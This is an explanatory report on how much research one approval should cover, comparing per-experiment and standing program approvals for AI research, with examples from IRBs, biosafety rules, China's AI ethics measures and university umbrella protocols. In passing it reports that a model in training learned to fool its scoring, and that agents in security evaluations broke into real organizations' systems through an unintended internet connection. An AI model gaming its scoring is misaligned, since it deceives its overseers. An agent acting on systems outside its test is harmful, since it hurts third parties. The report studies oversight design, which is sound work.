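# Standing Program Approvals and Per-Experiment Review in AI Research

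## What a research approval can cover

A research approval is a reviewer's permission to carry out research that has not yet begun. The reviewer may be a university committee, a government official or a company's safety team. The researcher describes the planned work, its risks and the precautions, and the reviewer approves it, rejects it or asks for changes first. The unit of review is whatever the reviewer approves or rejects, which can be as small as one experiment or as large as an organization that runs thousands. Its size determines how often the researcher has to ask for approval and how much the reviewer knows about the work when deciding.

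### Review boards for people and for genes

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on people. The system dates to the National Research Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Tuskegee Syphilis Study and similar abuses, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to reform the boards. The governing regulation is the Common Rule, which appears as *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, refuse it or require changes, and it decides by majority vote at a meeting except in low-risk cases.

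An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) does comparable work for laboratories that modify genes. It follows the Guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research; the current version dates from April 2024. The committee judges how dangerous the organism and the added genetic material are, and whether the laboratory's containment (its equipment, building and working practices) matches the danger. The Guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft replacement in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would also cover other biohazards, such as unmodified disease-causing microbes and toxins.

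Most AI research falls outside the rules for both human-subjects research and recombinant DNA research. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A language model is not a living individual, and training one does not put DNA into a cell. For example, *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair failing computer systems, lists IRB approval as "N/A" in its accompanying checklist, with a one-sentence explanation that the work involved no human subjects. The Common Rule also applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so it would mostly not cover a company testing software with its own money.

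Some AI research does involve people, and what an approval can cover is then less clear. For *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), hired annotators rated rewritten safety policies and the clarity of test questions. The checklist entry is again "N/A", on the ground that the annotators were doing work for hire and were not the subjects of the research. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) describes an open dispute over whether such workers count as research participants. McKee had a language model read the proceedings of two large AI conferences from 2021 to 2023. About 9% of the papers collected new data from people, and roughly a quarter of those reported an independent ethical review (54% at one conference, 10% at the other). Some researchers may have had a review and not mentioned it, so the true share could be higher.

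Medical AI is the clearest example of an approval that covers only one stage of a project. At the University of Washington, the IRB reviews medical school projects that develop AI systems with the university's patients or medical data. It approves each stage separately, from early exploration through validation to use in a clinical study, and researchers must submit a new application or a modification for each further stage.

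Even when an AI study falls within its remit, an IRB looks mainly at harm to participants. Under the Common Rule, the risks a board should weigh do not include the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, draw the same distinction between the direct effects of research on its subjects and its wider consequences. If volunteers watched a model break into a computer, for example, the board would be responsible for protecting the volunteers but not for what someone might later do with the finding.

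### What a machine learning experiment consists of

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a training run, the model makes predictions or attempts tasks, and software makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the results. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, so they can undo some mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, its staff saw signs that a model in training was learning to fool its scoring, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

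Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually shorter than the original training, to add or remove a skill, style or restriction. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results, without changing its weights. A common kind in computer security is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information.

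The model in such an exercise usually works as an AI agent, meaning that software lets it issue a command, read the result and decide what to try next, over many steps. This matters for review because an agent under test acts on computers, and a gap in the test environment may let it act on computers that belong to other people.

A run is one execution of a training or testing job. Evaluators do many repeat runs, partly because an agent may act differently each time. Anthropic advises outside testers to prepare for evaluations with hundreds or thousands of runs.

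### Four units of review

A lab may want to know whether its new language model can find flaws in software. Its staff build practice computers whose software has known flaws, connect the model to them as an agent, and count how many it finds.

At its most literal, per-experiment review would mean approving a single run, such as one version of a model tested against one practice machine with the internet connection off. The lab would have to ask again before the next run. IRBs instead approve a whole study, which may enroll hundreds of volunteers without a new vote for each. A lab could likewise treat a whole evaluation, with its thousand repeated runs, as one experiment. How much work one approval covers therefore depends partly on what counts as an experiment.

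The reviewer could instead approve the testing program. The approval would name the aim (measuring how well models find flaws), the models, the practice machines and the precautions. These limits are the approval's scope conditions, and new puzzles and practice machines that stayed within them would not need a new decision. Ethics boards use a similar approach called an umbrella protocol, which covers a group's related studies under one approval.

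A reviewer can instead approve the test procedure, after examining the sealed environment, how staff confirm it is sealed, the monitor that halts a run and the rules for storing any flaws the model finds. Any team in the lab could then use the procedure, even for a project the reviewer has never heard of. This is convenient, but it is also the weak point, because a procedure that safely contains a moderately capable model may not contain a highly capable one. Biosafety rules follow a related principle by sorting experiments into classes by organism and containment.

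The largest unit an approval can cover is the lab. The reviewer asks who is in charge of safety, what rules the staff follow and what records they keep, and then leaves the choice of experiments to the lab. US agencies ask research institutions for a similar commitment, a written promise to follow the rules called an assurance. Smaller approvals can still be required as well. Under the Common Rule, for example, an institution with an accepted assurance must still have an IRB approve each study that is not exempt.

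Approvals of a program, a procedure or an organization are all standing approvals, since one decision covers many later experiments. How long such a decision lasts is a separate matter from how much it covers, and so is the question of what sends the work back to the reviewer before the time is up. For the imaginary lab, the answers might look like this:

| Unit of review | What the reviewer approves | When the approval ends | What sends the lab back sooner |
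|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment | One run, or one batch of identical runs | When the run or batch finishes | Any change to the plan |
| Program | Flaw-finding tests on named models and practice machines | After a year | A new aim, or a much stronger model |
| Class of procedures | The sealed environment, its checks and its monitor | After two years | New network settings or a different monitor |
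| Organization | The lab's rules, staff and records | After four years | A serious incident, or a rewrite of the rules |

An approval that covers more doesn't have to last longer. A reviewer could approve a lab for a month, or one very slow experiment for a decade. Real rules set scope and duration separately. NIH's draft biosafety policy would let a committee approve research for at most three years, after which the researcher would have to make a new submission. During those three years, the researcher would need approval before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment. The Common Rule requires review at least once a year for most studies that needed the full board's approval, and investigators may not change an approved study without permission unless they must remove an immediate hazard to a subject.

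An expiry date allows reviewers to catch gradual changes that nobody reported. For sudden ones, an approval can also include a change trigger, meaning a change in the work that sends it back for review. An AI lab may replace its best model within months, so a yearly expiry date alone would often lead to review too late.

### Exemption and registration

Two other arrangements also let researchers proceed without asking each time, and people easily mistake them for standing approvals.

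An exemption means that the rules require no review of a particular study, because whoever wrote them judged the whole category harmless enough. The Common Rule, for instance, exempts taste tests of wholesome food without additives and many anonymous surveys. In practice, a few exempt categories still need a limited IRB check, mostly on privacy, and IFP describes exempt studies as passing through an administrative review. The difference from a standing approval matters when something goes wrong. An IRB can suspend or end an approval if researchers ignore its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, but a fully exempt study has no approval to withdraw.

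Registration means that the researcher tells the authority about the work, and the authority makes no decision. Work can be both exempt and registered. For example, Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021) requires researchers to register experiments with the biosafety committee even if the Guidelines exempt them.

The form's name is a poor guide to the kind of review involved, though. Under the current Guidelines, a researcher who wants to modify a disease-causing microbe files a "registration document" and needs the committee's consent before starting. For a lower-risk class of experiments, the same document serves as notification. The researcher files it on starting work and may continue unless the committee stops the experiment after reviewing the document. Because the committee can refuse in both cases, neither is mere registration.

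The same distinction applies to whole organizations. Institutions now register their biosafety committees with NIH and update the details each year. NIH (2026) compares this with its proposed rules, under which an institution would instead submit an assurance that needs NIH's approval.

For the software-flaw lab, an exemption might cover tests of old, public models on published puzzles. A register would give a regulator a list of the lab's evaluations but no power over them. With a standing approval, the lab could run its tests freely within limits set by a reviewer, who could revoke the approval.

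### Two worries about the size of an approval

One worry about approving research in small units is that paperwork will spread to harmless work. IFP describes a rare-disease study that took two and a half years to approve, though it used only stored tissue samples and such research normally qualifies for the lightest review. The university made the investigators work through an application writer on its staff, and the first draft took six months. IFP blames federal inspections around 2000 that focused on documentation, which universities then hired compliance staff to produce. IFP is campaigning to let researchers choose their own board, and the striking case it picked may not be typical. But it also cites a review of 52 studies, which found that boards differ widely in speed and judgment even on identical protocols. Those differences are harder to attribute to the risks of the research.

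Approving each run separately would multiply the paperwork in machine learning. In July 2026, Anthropic staff reviewed 141,006 past runs of the company's security evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Approving those runs individually, at five minutes each, would have taken about 11,750 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work for one reviewer.

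The opposite worry is that a blanket permission lets dangerous work through, as the same runs illustrate. In six of them, models that were supposed to attack practice targets broke into the systems of three real organizations. The test environment should have had no internet connection, but it had one because of a misunderstanding between the company and an outside partner. Anthropic reported that the count had risen to four incidents by September, all in evaluations from that partner. These were a company's testing arrangements with a contractor, so they are little direct evidence about formal approvals. But a reviewer who had approved the procedure on paper would also have approved the open connection for every later run.

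A separate file for each run might not have done better. The prompt in all six runs stated that the model had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew otherwise. A reviewer could have read that sentence 141,006 times with no reason to doubt it, and someone would have had to test the connection to find the error.

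## Reviewing each experiment or activity separately

The argument for reviewing each experiment separately has four premises. The danger in an experiment usually lies in its details, such as which model the researchers use or whether a test machine can reach the internet. Nobody knows those details until the researchers specify the experiment. An outside reviewer may see a problem that the team has missed. And a bad experiment is easiest to stop before it starts, when it has used few resources and harmed no one. If these premises are right, a reviewer should look at every experiment after its plan is complete and before anyone runs it.

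### How well the argument holds up

Details can matter. In the imaginary lab that tests whether models can find software flaws, two tests could share a title, a model and a practice machine and differ only in whether the internet connection was on. A reviewer who had approved "tests on practice machines" for the coming year might never learn which setting the team used.

But most details have no bearing on safety, and machine learning experiments have many such details. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a system called autoresearch, in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent reads the training code, changes something, such as the learning rate (which sets how large the adjustments to the weights are), and trains the model, typically for five minutes. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise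 returns to the previous version. These experiments all differ in their details, but a safety reviewer would have comments on almost none of them.

There are also risks that no single experiment would reveal. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. This work was not dangerous, but a reviewer who considered such changes one at a time could approve a long series of small gains without ever deciding whether their combined effect was acceptable. A lab worried about how quickly its models were getting better at breaking into computers would learn little from a separate record of each change. Reviewers also learn less from each new case as a type of research becomes familiar, and NIH ended its own case-by-case review of human gene-transfer trials in 2019.

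Broad approvals are difficult because details emerge late. A reviewer who approves a program in January can't examine a test that the team will design in June. In automated research, however, almost no time passes between specifying an experiment and running it. Karpathy's agent writes a change and immediately starts training on it, so reviewing each experiment would require the agent to wait for an answer every time.

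The experiment that runs may also differ from the one the researcher or agent first wrote down. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that managed four machine learning projects for more than 30 days. The system briefly tested experiments before training, and 18% of these dry runs failed. If a reviewer had already approved the faulty versions, any repaired version would have needed another review.

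Tests of AI agents leave even more undecided at the time of review, because no one can review an agent's commands before the agent chooses them. The reviewer can only decide which machines the agent may reach, how long it may work and what will halt it. Approving a single agent test therefore means approving limits, much as a standing approval does, but for one test only.

It is harder to test whether an outsider sees what the team misses. The best evidence would be comparisons of similar experiments with and without outside review, which are rare. The answer seems to depend a good deal on who the outsider is. Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理* ("AI and Ethics"), interviewed Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University. Liu says that the ability of Chinese ethics committees is uneven, and that members can't all be familiar with fields such as stem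 cells or brain-computer interfaces, so a committee needs experts in the field or at least independent advisers. This is one ethicist's judgment about medicine, but the review of 52 studies that IFP cites supports it, because if boards reach different conclusions on identical protocols, some of them must be missing problems or objecting without good reason.

Someone outside the team also has to examine each experiment. Federal investigators found in 2001 that review boards at Johns Hopkins University had never discussed most protocols individually at a meeting. A reviewer who reads only the plan can also repeat the team's mistake. For example, a reviewer who read only the plan for Anthropic's security tests would have wrongly believed the tests were offline.

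How much stopping a run early saves depends on the run's length and on whether its effects are reversible. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks looking for better neural network designs. Its typical run took around two and a half hours, and the longest took about six days. Halting a typical run halfway would waste little, but a 30-day wait for permission would last nearly 300 times as long as the run.

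The case for stopping early is much stronger when harm is permanent. Engineers can restore a model from a checkpoint, but they can't take back stolen data or a published set of weights. But a reviewer who decides before the work starts knows less than at any later time. When the effects are easy to undo, the results of ten small runs may reveal more than a careful reading of the plan.

The argument therefore works best for unusual experiments whose harm would be hard to reverse. It applies well even to a five-minute test of a highly capable model with access to real networks, but poorly to a week-long run that tries a new learning rate on a small model.

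### What counts as one experiment

Anyone who wants to review each experiment must first be able to count them, and machine learning has no agreed way to do it.

The simplest approach is to count runs, but this requires deciding which runs to include. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* reports that its agent submitted about 150 training jobs, and counts about 130 of them as substantive. The rest, including misconfigured launches, lasted less than five minutes and used almost no computing time. Excluding them makes sense when measuring compute, but a safety reviewer might be more interested in the misconfigured launches than in any of the other runs.

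Researchers often need many runs to answer one question. In a sweep, they repeat the same job with different settings. Five learning rates, four batch sizes (the number of examples the model processes at once) and three random starting points would make 60 runs. Comparing two training methods this way would double that. A single reported result can also combine several runs. *Prime Agent* (2026) tests agents on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and each record is an average over eight runs with different random seeds.

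Checkpoints raise the opposite problem, because one run can produce many models. Suppose a lab trains a large model for three months and saves a copy every day. That is one run, but a copy from the last week may be able to break into computers that a copy from the first week could not. A reviewer who approved the run at the start would have approved about 90 models before any of them existed. A sweep of 60 small runs, by contrast, may produce 60 models that nobody could tell apart in use. The number of runs can therefore overstate or understate how much there is to review.

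Agents make experiments even harder to count, since a person may assign one task and the agent may turn it into hundreds of runs. In *RSI-Master* (2026), an "autonomous research run" is a session of up to 12 hours in which AI agents try to improve a language model. In the single-agent version, the agent prepares the data, trains the model, evaluates it and decides what to try next. A human who approved the session would know the starting model, the hardware and the time limit, but not which experiments the agent would run. The paper also compares its system with Kimi Agent Swarm, in which several agents explore different directions at once.

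Some of an agent's experiments may not appear in the list of training jobs, so a rule that required approval for each training job would not cover them. The agents in *Prime Agent* sometimes tested an idea on made-up data before launching a training run. To count these side experiments, researchers had to classify them by hand from complete records of 18 agent sessions. The number also depended on the software around the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run under Prime Agent as under Claude Code.

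Benchmarks for AI research agents mostly count tasks instead. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) surveys these benchmarks, including one with 13 machine learning tasks and another with seven research-engineering problems. A third benchmark takes complete experiments from 51 published papers, so an experiment there is roughly whatever the source paper presents as one. These choices suit benchmarks because their designers set the tasks in advance, but an agent doing open-ended research may invent its own tasks.

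Public counts from automated research projects show how much the totals vary:

| Project | Period | Reported number | What counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, overnight run (VentureBeat) | One night | 126 | A change to the code, followed by a short training run |
| Autoresearch, longer run (Fortune) | Two days | 700 | An experiment |
| *Deep Researcher Agent* | More than 30 days, four projects | More than 500 | A cycle of the agent's work |
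| *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* | About ten weeks | About 130 | A training run of at least five minutes |

The projects used very different amounts of hardware and different definitions, so the table can't serve as a productivity ranking. For example, VentureBeat describes the two-day total as about 700 "autonomous changes", which is not the term Fortune uses. The figures also describe individual projects, and a large lab runs many at once. The 141,006 runs that Anthropic's staff reviewed in July 2026 were all security evaluations, and training jobs would add to that number.

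It would make more sense for reviewers to group runs by what could go wrong than by which scientific question they answer. Runs that use the same model, test environment and permissions expose outsiders to much the same risk, so they could count as one experiment however many settings the team tries. If the team swapped in a much more capable model, that would be a new experiment even if the question stayed the same. Under this definition, the 60-run sweep would be one experiment, and the three-month training run could be several. Researchers who must apply for each experiment have a reason to describe their experiments as broadly as they can, and a definition based on models and permissions would leave them less room to do so.

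### How many reviewers it would take

A hypothetical lab carries out 100,000 runs a year across 40 research programs. If every run needs one hour of review, the lab needs 50 full-time reviewers, each working 2,000 hours a year. If the lab instead seeks approval for each program, and each approval takes 30 hours, the total is 1,200 hours, less than one reviewer's year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, so it is worth changing them:

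| What the reviewer approves | Decisions a year | Time for each | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run | 100,000 | 1 hour | 100,000 | 50 |
| A run, reviewed quickly | 100,000 | 5 minutes | 8,333 | About 4 |
| A group of 50 similar runs | 2,000 | 1 hour | 2,000 | 1 |
| A program | 40 | 30 hours | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| A program, reviewed very thoroughly | 40 | 300 hours | 12,000 | 6 |

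Grouping the runs reduces the review load almost as much as moving to program approvals does. A single reviewer could still decide on each experiment separately if the lab counted 50 runs as one experiment. People who disagree about whether per-experiment review is feasible may therefore be disagreeing about what counts as an experiment.

The program figure also leaves something out. Thirty hours spread over 2,500 runs is about 43 seconds a run. Program review takes so little time because the reviewer doesn't look at most of what happens, and some of the time saved will be spent later on requests to change the program. If each of the 40 programs led to ten such requests a year, at five hours each, they would add 2,000 hours, and the lab would need 1.6 reviewers rather than 0.6, which is still far below 50.

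A company that spends billions of dollars on computing might be able to afford fifty reviewers, but delay would still be a problem. At an hour each, reviewing the 126 experiments in the overnight autoresearch run would have taken 126 hours, compared with about ten and a half hours of training. More reviewers would not have helped much, because the agent needed the result of one experiment before it could choose the next.

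Software could shorten the review. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that a team led by the university released a new version of an AI agent for ethics review in July 2026. An automated reviewer that took one minute per run could review 100,000 runs in about 1,667 hours. The lab would first need evidence that such a reviewer detects the problems a human expert would. It would also have to consider that a reviewer similar to the model that designed the experiment may overlook the same problems, which would make the review less independent.

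### China's review of AI activities

China has a national system of separate review that covers AI research, based on two sets of trial measures. The general measures have applied since December 2023 and cover research on people and animals, along with other work that may raise ethical risks in areas such as health, the environment or public order. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The second set covers only AI. Ten government departments, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued it on March 20, 2026, and it became public in early April. *警钟长鸣*, from the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), contains the Chinese text. The general measures apply to anything the AI measures do not address.

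Universities, companies and other organizations that do AI research must set up ethics committees. Each approval is for an "activity", and the person in charge of it applies to the committee before starting. An organization without a suitable committee can use an outside service center. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that a research institute under MIIT was preparing to open one.

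Not all AI work needs an application. The AI measures cover research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Under the general measures, researchers assess these risks themselves, using a method their committee has drawn up, and apply if the work falls within the rules. This weakens the protection that outside review is supposed to provide, because a team that overlooks a risk may also conclude that it does not need to apply.

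The unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* lists what an application contains. The largest part is a plan that covers the project's background, aims, people and funding, and explains how the algorithm works. It also gives the data sources, testing methods, expected software or hardware, and likely users. The applicant adds an assessment of the ethical risks, with arrangements for monitoring and emergencies, and a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

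Under the ordinary procedure, at least five committee members must attend the meeting, including people from different fields such as AI, ethics and law. Outside experts may advise but not vote. The general measures require a two-thirds majority of those present. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, though it can extend the period for complex cases or incomplete materials. It considers human well-being, fairness, whether people can control and trust the system, transparency, accountability and privacy.

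The English text from Geopolitechs lists the possible decisions as approval, approval after modification and disapproval. In the Chinese text, the middle option is to modify the plan and review it again, so an applicant who has made the changes still needs approval. An applicant who objects to a decision has three working days to appeal. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

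Under a simplified procedure, a form of delegated review, the committee's chair selects two members to decide on behalf of the whole committee. The procedure is available for activities no riskier than daily life, for small changes to an approved plan that don't worsen its balance of risks and benefits, and for follow-up reviews of work that hasn't changed much. If the two members disagree, have doubts or want to refuse approval, the case goes to a full meeting under the ordinary procedure.

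After approval, the committee must normally review the activity again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work. The person in charge must report changes in risk without waiting for the next review.

Some activities need a second opinion from experts whom a government department brings together. There are three categories:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health;
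- models, applications and other systems that can sway public opinion or mobilize people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

All three come from a seven-item list in the 2023 measures, whose other items concern biology and medicine. The organization's own committee must approve the activity first. A panel then has 30 days to judge whether that approval followed the rules and was reasonable, and the committee bases its final decision on the panel's opinion. Under the measures, the panel must have at least five experts in the field, along with specialists in areas such as ethics and law, and can't include members of the original committee. Listed activities must also have follow-up reviews at least every six months, which is more often than usual.

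SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, points out in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* that the list is not a formal classification of AI systems by risk. It only determines which activities go to the experts. The list is also narrow for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't mention models that can break into computers or help make weapons. The flaw-finding lab might need its committee's approval on grounds of public order. Its tests would reach the government's experts only if someone decided that the agent was a highly autonomous decision-making system in a setting with safety risks.

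Under Article 26 of the AI measures, an activity may be exempt from expert re-examination if it already needs registration, filing or a license under the rules for synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services, and officials check ethics as part of that process. The organization's own committee must still approve the work. MIIT's science and technology department says in China Electronics News' *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

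Its practical effect could be large, since many systems that can influence public opinion are also public online services that have to register. For these systems, a review of the product may replace the experts' review of the research behind it. A model that a lab builds and tests but never offers to the public may have no registration to rely on, so it would still go to the experts if it were on the list.

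### Whether an activity is a run or a program

Neither set of measures defines "activity", but the term almost certainly means something larger than a single run. It would make no sense to describe the funding, staff and future users of a five-minute training job, or to hold a follow-up review of one within 12 months. If a quorum of five had to meet for an hour about each of the hypothetical lab's 100,000 runs, the meetings would take 500,000 working hours a year, enough to occupy 250 people full-time.

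An activity looks much more like a project. It has a person in charge, an aim and a plan, and small changes to the plan don't require a new application. Several organizations can carry out an activity together and accept one another's reviews. In the interview with Zhang, Liu supports this mutual recognition as a way to save time but warns that it must not turn into no review at all.

A large project of this kind has most features of a program approval. One decision covers all the experiments in the plan, and the general measures treat work beyond the approved scope as a violation. Under these measures, if a change to the plan or in outside circumstances may have altered the risks, the person in charge must tell the committee, which can recommend a pause and can require a new review. The AI measures don't set legal penalties, so any penalties have to come from other laws, such as those on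 cybersecurity and data protection.

The applicant initially decides where one activity ends and the next begins. A university group might apply separately for each paper it hopes to write. A company might apply once to "develop and test the next version of the model", and that approval could cover many thousands of runs. The measures set no limit on how much one approval can cover. A committee could refuse a plan as too vague, because applicants must give details about algorithms, data and testing. But those details describe how the project's leaders expect it to go, and when AI agents do the research, much of the plan may not exist until the work is under way.

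Organizations must register each listed activity on a national platform within 30 days of approval, including its plan and review results, and must report on the work every year. The government could compare the plans to find out how applicants use this freedom, such as whether some put in one application what others divide into twenty. That comparison would be harder for most AI research, because unlisted activities don't have to appear on the platform individually.

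MIIT has been testing the system in selected cities. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) says the program would begin in regions with national pilot zones for AI, and that it was prompted by risks such as algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. The pilots ran from June 1 to November 30, 2026. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each participating province nominated one or two cities, and MIIT was to monitor progress every month. The cities were also to help write technical standards based on what worked.

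The cities submit their summary reports after the pilots end, and no results appear to be public yet. The most useful figures would be how long committees took, how often they refused or changed a plan, and how many experiments a typical application covered. Even complete reports may contain little evidence about expert re-examination, because the program asked provincial authorities for as few as three such reviews in six months.

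## One approval for a program of related studies

A program approval needs clearer boundaries than China's measures set, because one decision can cover many studies only if people can tell which studies belong to it. A program's studies may share an aim, a team, a method or a set of data. For the flaw-finding lab, a shared aim would bring in every study of how well models find software flaws. A shared team would bring in whatever the same five people did next, and a shared method would let anyone use the sealed practice machines for any question. If the studies only had to share data, the program might consist entirely of later analyses of the test records.

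When one approval covers a program of related studies, the reviewer can examine their shared features once and carefully, but largely doesn't see how the studies differ. US universities that offer umbrella protocols set different limits on what one protocol can cover.

### Stanford's umbrella protocol

Under Stanford University's *Non-Medical IRB Umbrella Protocol*, one approval covers multiple studies on the same topic within one lab. More than one faculty member in the lab may contribute, but one takes final responsibility as Protocol Director. A protocol can't span several labs or a whole department.

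A psychology lab that studies how people judge whether a photograph is real might first ask the IRB's staff whether an umbrella protocol would suit the work. It would then apply for expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member decides on low-risk research on the board's behalf. An umbrella protocol can't be exempt, so a lab that runs only anonymous surveys might do better to seek exemptions one at a time.

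The lab can generally submit sample photographs instead of the full set if the samples let the board understand what participants will see, and the board can ask for more. The lab gives a range for session length, and either an hourly rate or a range for pay. In effect, the board approves the limits and the lab sets the details of each study within them.

The rules are stricter for surveys and interviews. The lab must attach all the ones it develops specifically for the research, which is awkward for a program lasting years because the later surveys won't have been written when the lab applies. The published rules don't specify whether each new survey needs its own submission.

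Four kinds of change require a modification, meaning a request to amend the approved protocol:

- a new study population, or a new setting such as in-person sessions in an online protocol;
- a significant change in length, such as following people over time when the approved studies each took a day;
- a new procedure, such as an experimental intervention in a survey study;
- any change that would require the lab to rewrite its consent form.

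The lab can apparently run its sixtieth photograph study on the same approval as its first if nothing on this list changes, because a new study is not on the list. The consent form is a useful trigger because it contains what participants need to know before they agree, so a change that makes the form wrong probably matters to them. AI research that involves no participants has no equivalent document, so a reviewer would have to write the list of important changes from scratch.

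The approval can cover any number of studies, but the lab must go through continuing review each year and give a status update for every study. After five years the approval ends and the lab must submit a new protocol. This may be a revised copy of the old one, but the Protocol Director has to check the copy. Copying saves work, but it could also carry forward an outdated description of the lab.

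Stanford University excludes some research from these umbrella protocols. Studies of prisoners need their own protocol, and studies of children must be separate from studies of adults. A student may work under an umbrella protocol if the project directly serves its existing aims, but the lab shouldn't add a new aim to accommodate a student. Federally funded projects also need separate protocols, because the funding agencies have further requirements. Excluding these projects limits what AI developers can learn from the arrangement, because the remaining work is mostly outside the Common Rule, where the university has more freedom to set its own rules.

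### Different rules at three other universities

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Umbrella & Outcomes Protocols* sets a narrower test for applications submitted after December 10, 2025. The studies must share a hypothesis, a set of investigators and a data set, and have similar designs. Most of the document's examples are studies that reuse material from ordinary patient care, such as scans, stored samples or a department's records of how patients fared after a certain operation. The research should generally involve minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine examination, though the board can make exceptions.

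Applicants at Wisconsin must explain how investigators will propose projects under the umbrella, and whether the lead investigator or a committee will check that each one fits. Much of the screening therefore happens inside the program. The lead investigator keeps a list describing every project, which the IRB can inspect. The university also excludes studies that test the safety or effectiveness of an AI algorithm that counts as a medical device, unless the IRB grants a specific exception.

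Florida State University's *Umbrella Research Projects* describes a different arrangement with the same name. The umbrella is a general research framework, not a study itself. It usually doesn't expire and needs no continuing review, but researchers must submit every sub-study to the IRB as a modification, on a form much like an ordinary study protocol. They avoid opening a new application each time, though they still wait for a decision.

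The University of Iowa (2022) allows umbrella projects only for minimal-risk research. In these projects, several researchers carry out sub-projects that follow a common pattern. To add a sub-project, the lead investigator submits a modification with the details, the signatures of both investigators and an updated log. In one example, business students answer surveys about consumer choices. The questions vary, but each study asks participants to choose from a set of options.

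Iowa also says that a single investigator who runs a study in waves, with slight changes to the stimuli, does not have an umbrella project. The imaginary photograph lab nearly fits that description. It is a natural candidate for an umbrella protocol at Stanford, but at Iowa it would presumably put the waves into an ordinary application.

| University | What the studies share | How a new study joins | When the approval ends |
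|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | One lab and one topic | No new decision, unless it involves a listed change | After five years |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Hypothesis, investigators, data and similar design | The lead investigator or a committee checks that it fits | No fixed limit, but the IRB may require a new application |
| Florida State University | A general research objective | The IRB reviews it as a modification | Usually when the researchers close the project |
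| University of Iowa | A common pattern of research | The lead investigator submits a modification and a signed form | No fixed limit, but most projects have a review every two years |

The second and third columns matter more than the name. Stanford and Wisconsin grant full standing approvals, because a study that fits the approval can begin without further board review. Florida State's approval doesn't need to expire because it authorizes so little by itself, and sub-studies still need their own review. A company that copied the "no expiry" rule without the sub-study reviews would have a much weaker safeguard than Florida State's.

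Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements to see which saves the most time or misses the most problems. The rules show what several boards are willing to approve, and most of that is low-risk work.

### Funding before the plans exist

A funder often has to commit money to a program before anyone can describe its experiments. Section 46.118 of the Common Rule covers this situation, and Montana State University's *118 Regulation* reproduces the parallel text, section 690.118. The rule applies to grants under which an institution will choose the projects later, training grants whose students have yet to choose theirs, and projects in which work with people depends on earlier steps, such as studying animals or purifying a compound.

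The funder may award money for the program in these cases. Unless the research is waived or exempt, however, no human subjects may take part in a project until an IRB has approved that particular project and the institution has certified the approval to the funding agency.

Before the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, this was an exception. Institutions generally had to certify that an IRB had reviewed each grant application as well as the research itself. The older section 118 survives in the Justice Department's regulations under the title *Applications and proposals lacking definite plans for involvement of human subjects*. It says that applications without definite plans "need not be reviewed by an IRB before an award may be made."

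The revision generally ended IRB review of grant applications for studies that began on or after January 21, 2019. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the rule for the US health department, wrote that experience suggested reviewing applications was not a productive use of a board's time (OHRP, 2020). It expected no loss of protection because boards would still review the study protocols. Its guidance gives no figures for the time saved or the problems boards had caught in applications.

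The change is a reason not to approve a program too early, but only a weak reason to avoid approving large programs. A Stanford umbrella protocol may cover more studies than a grant does, yet it lets the board see what will happen to participants. A grant application may contain almost none of this information, even if it describes the scientific aim in detail. An AI company could similarly grant a team computing time for a year but withhold permission for any run on its most capable model until a reviewer had seen the plan.

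### Animal research projects in the European Union

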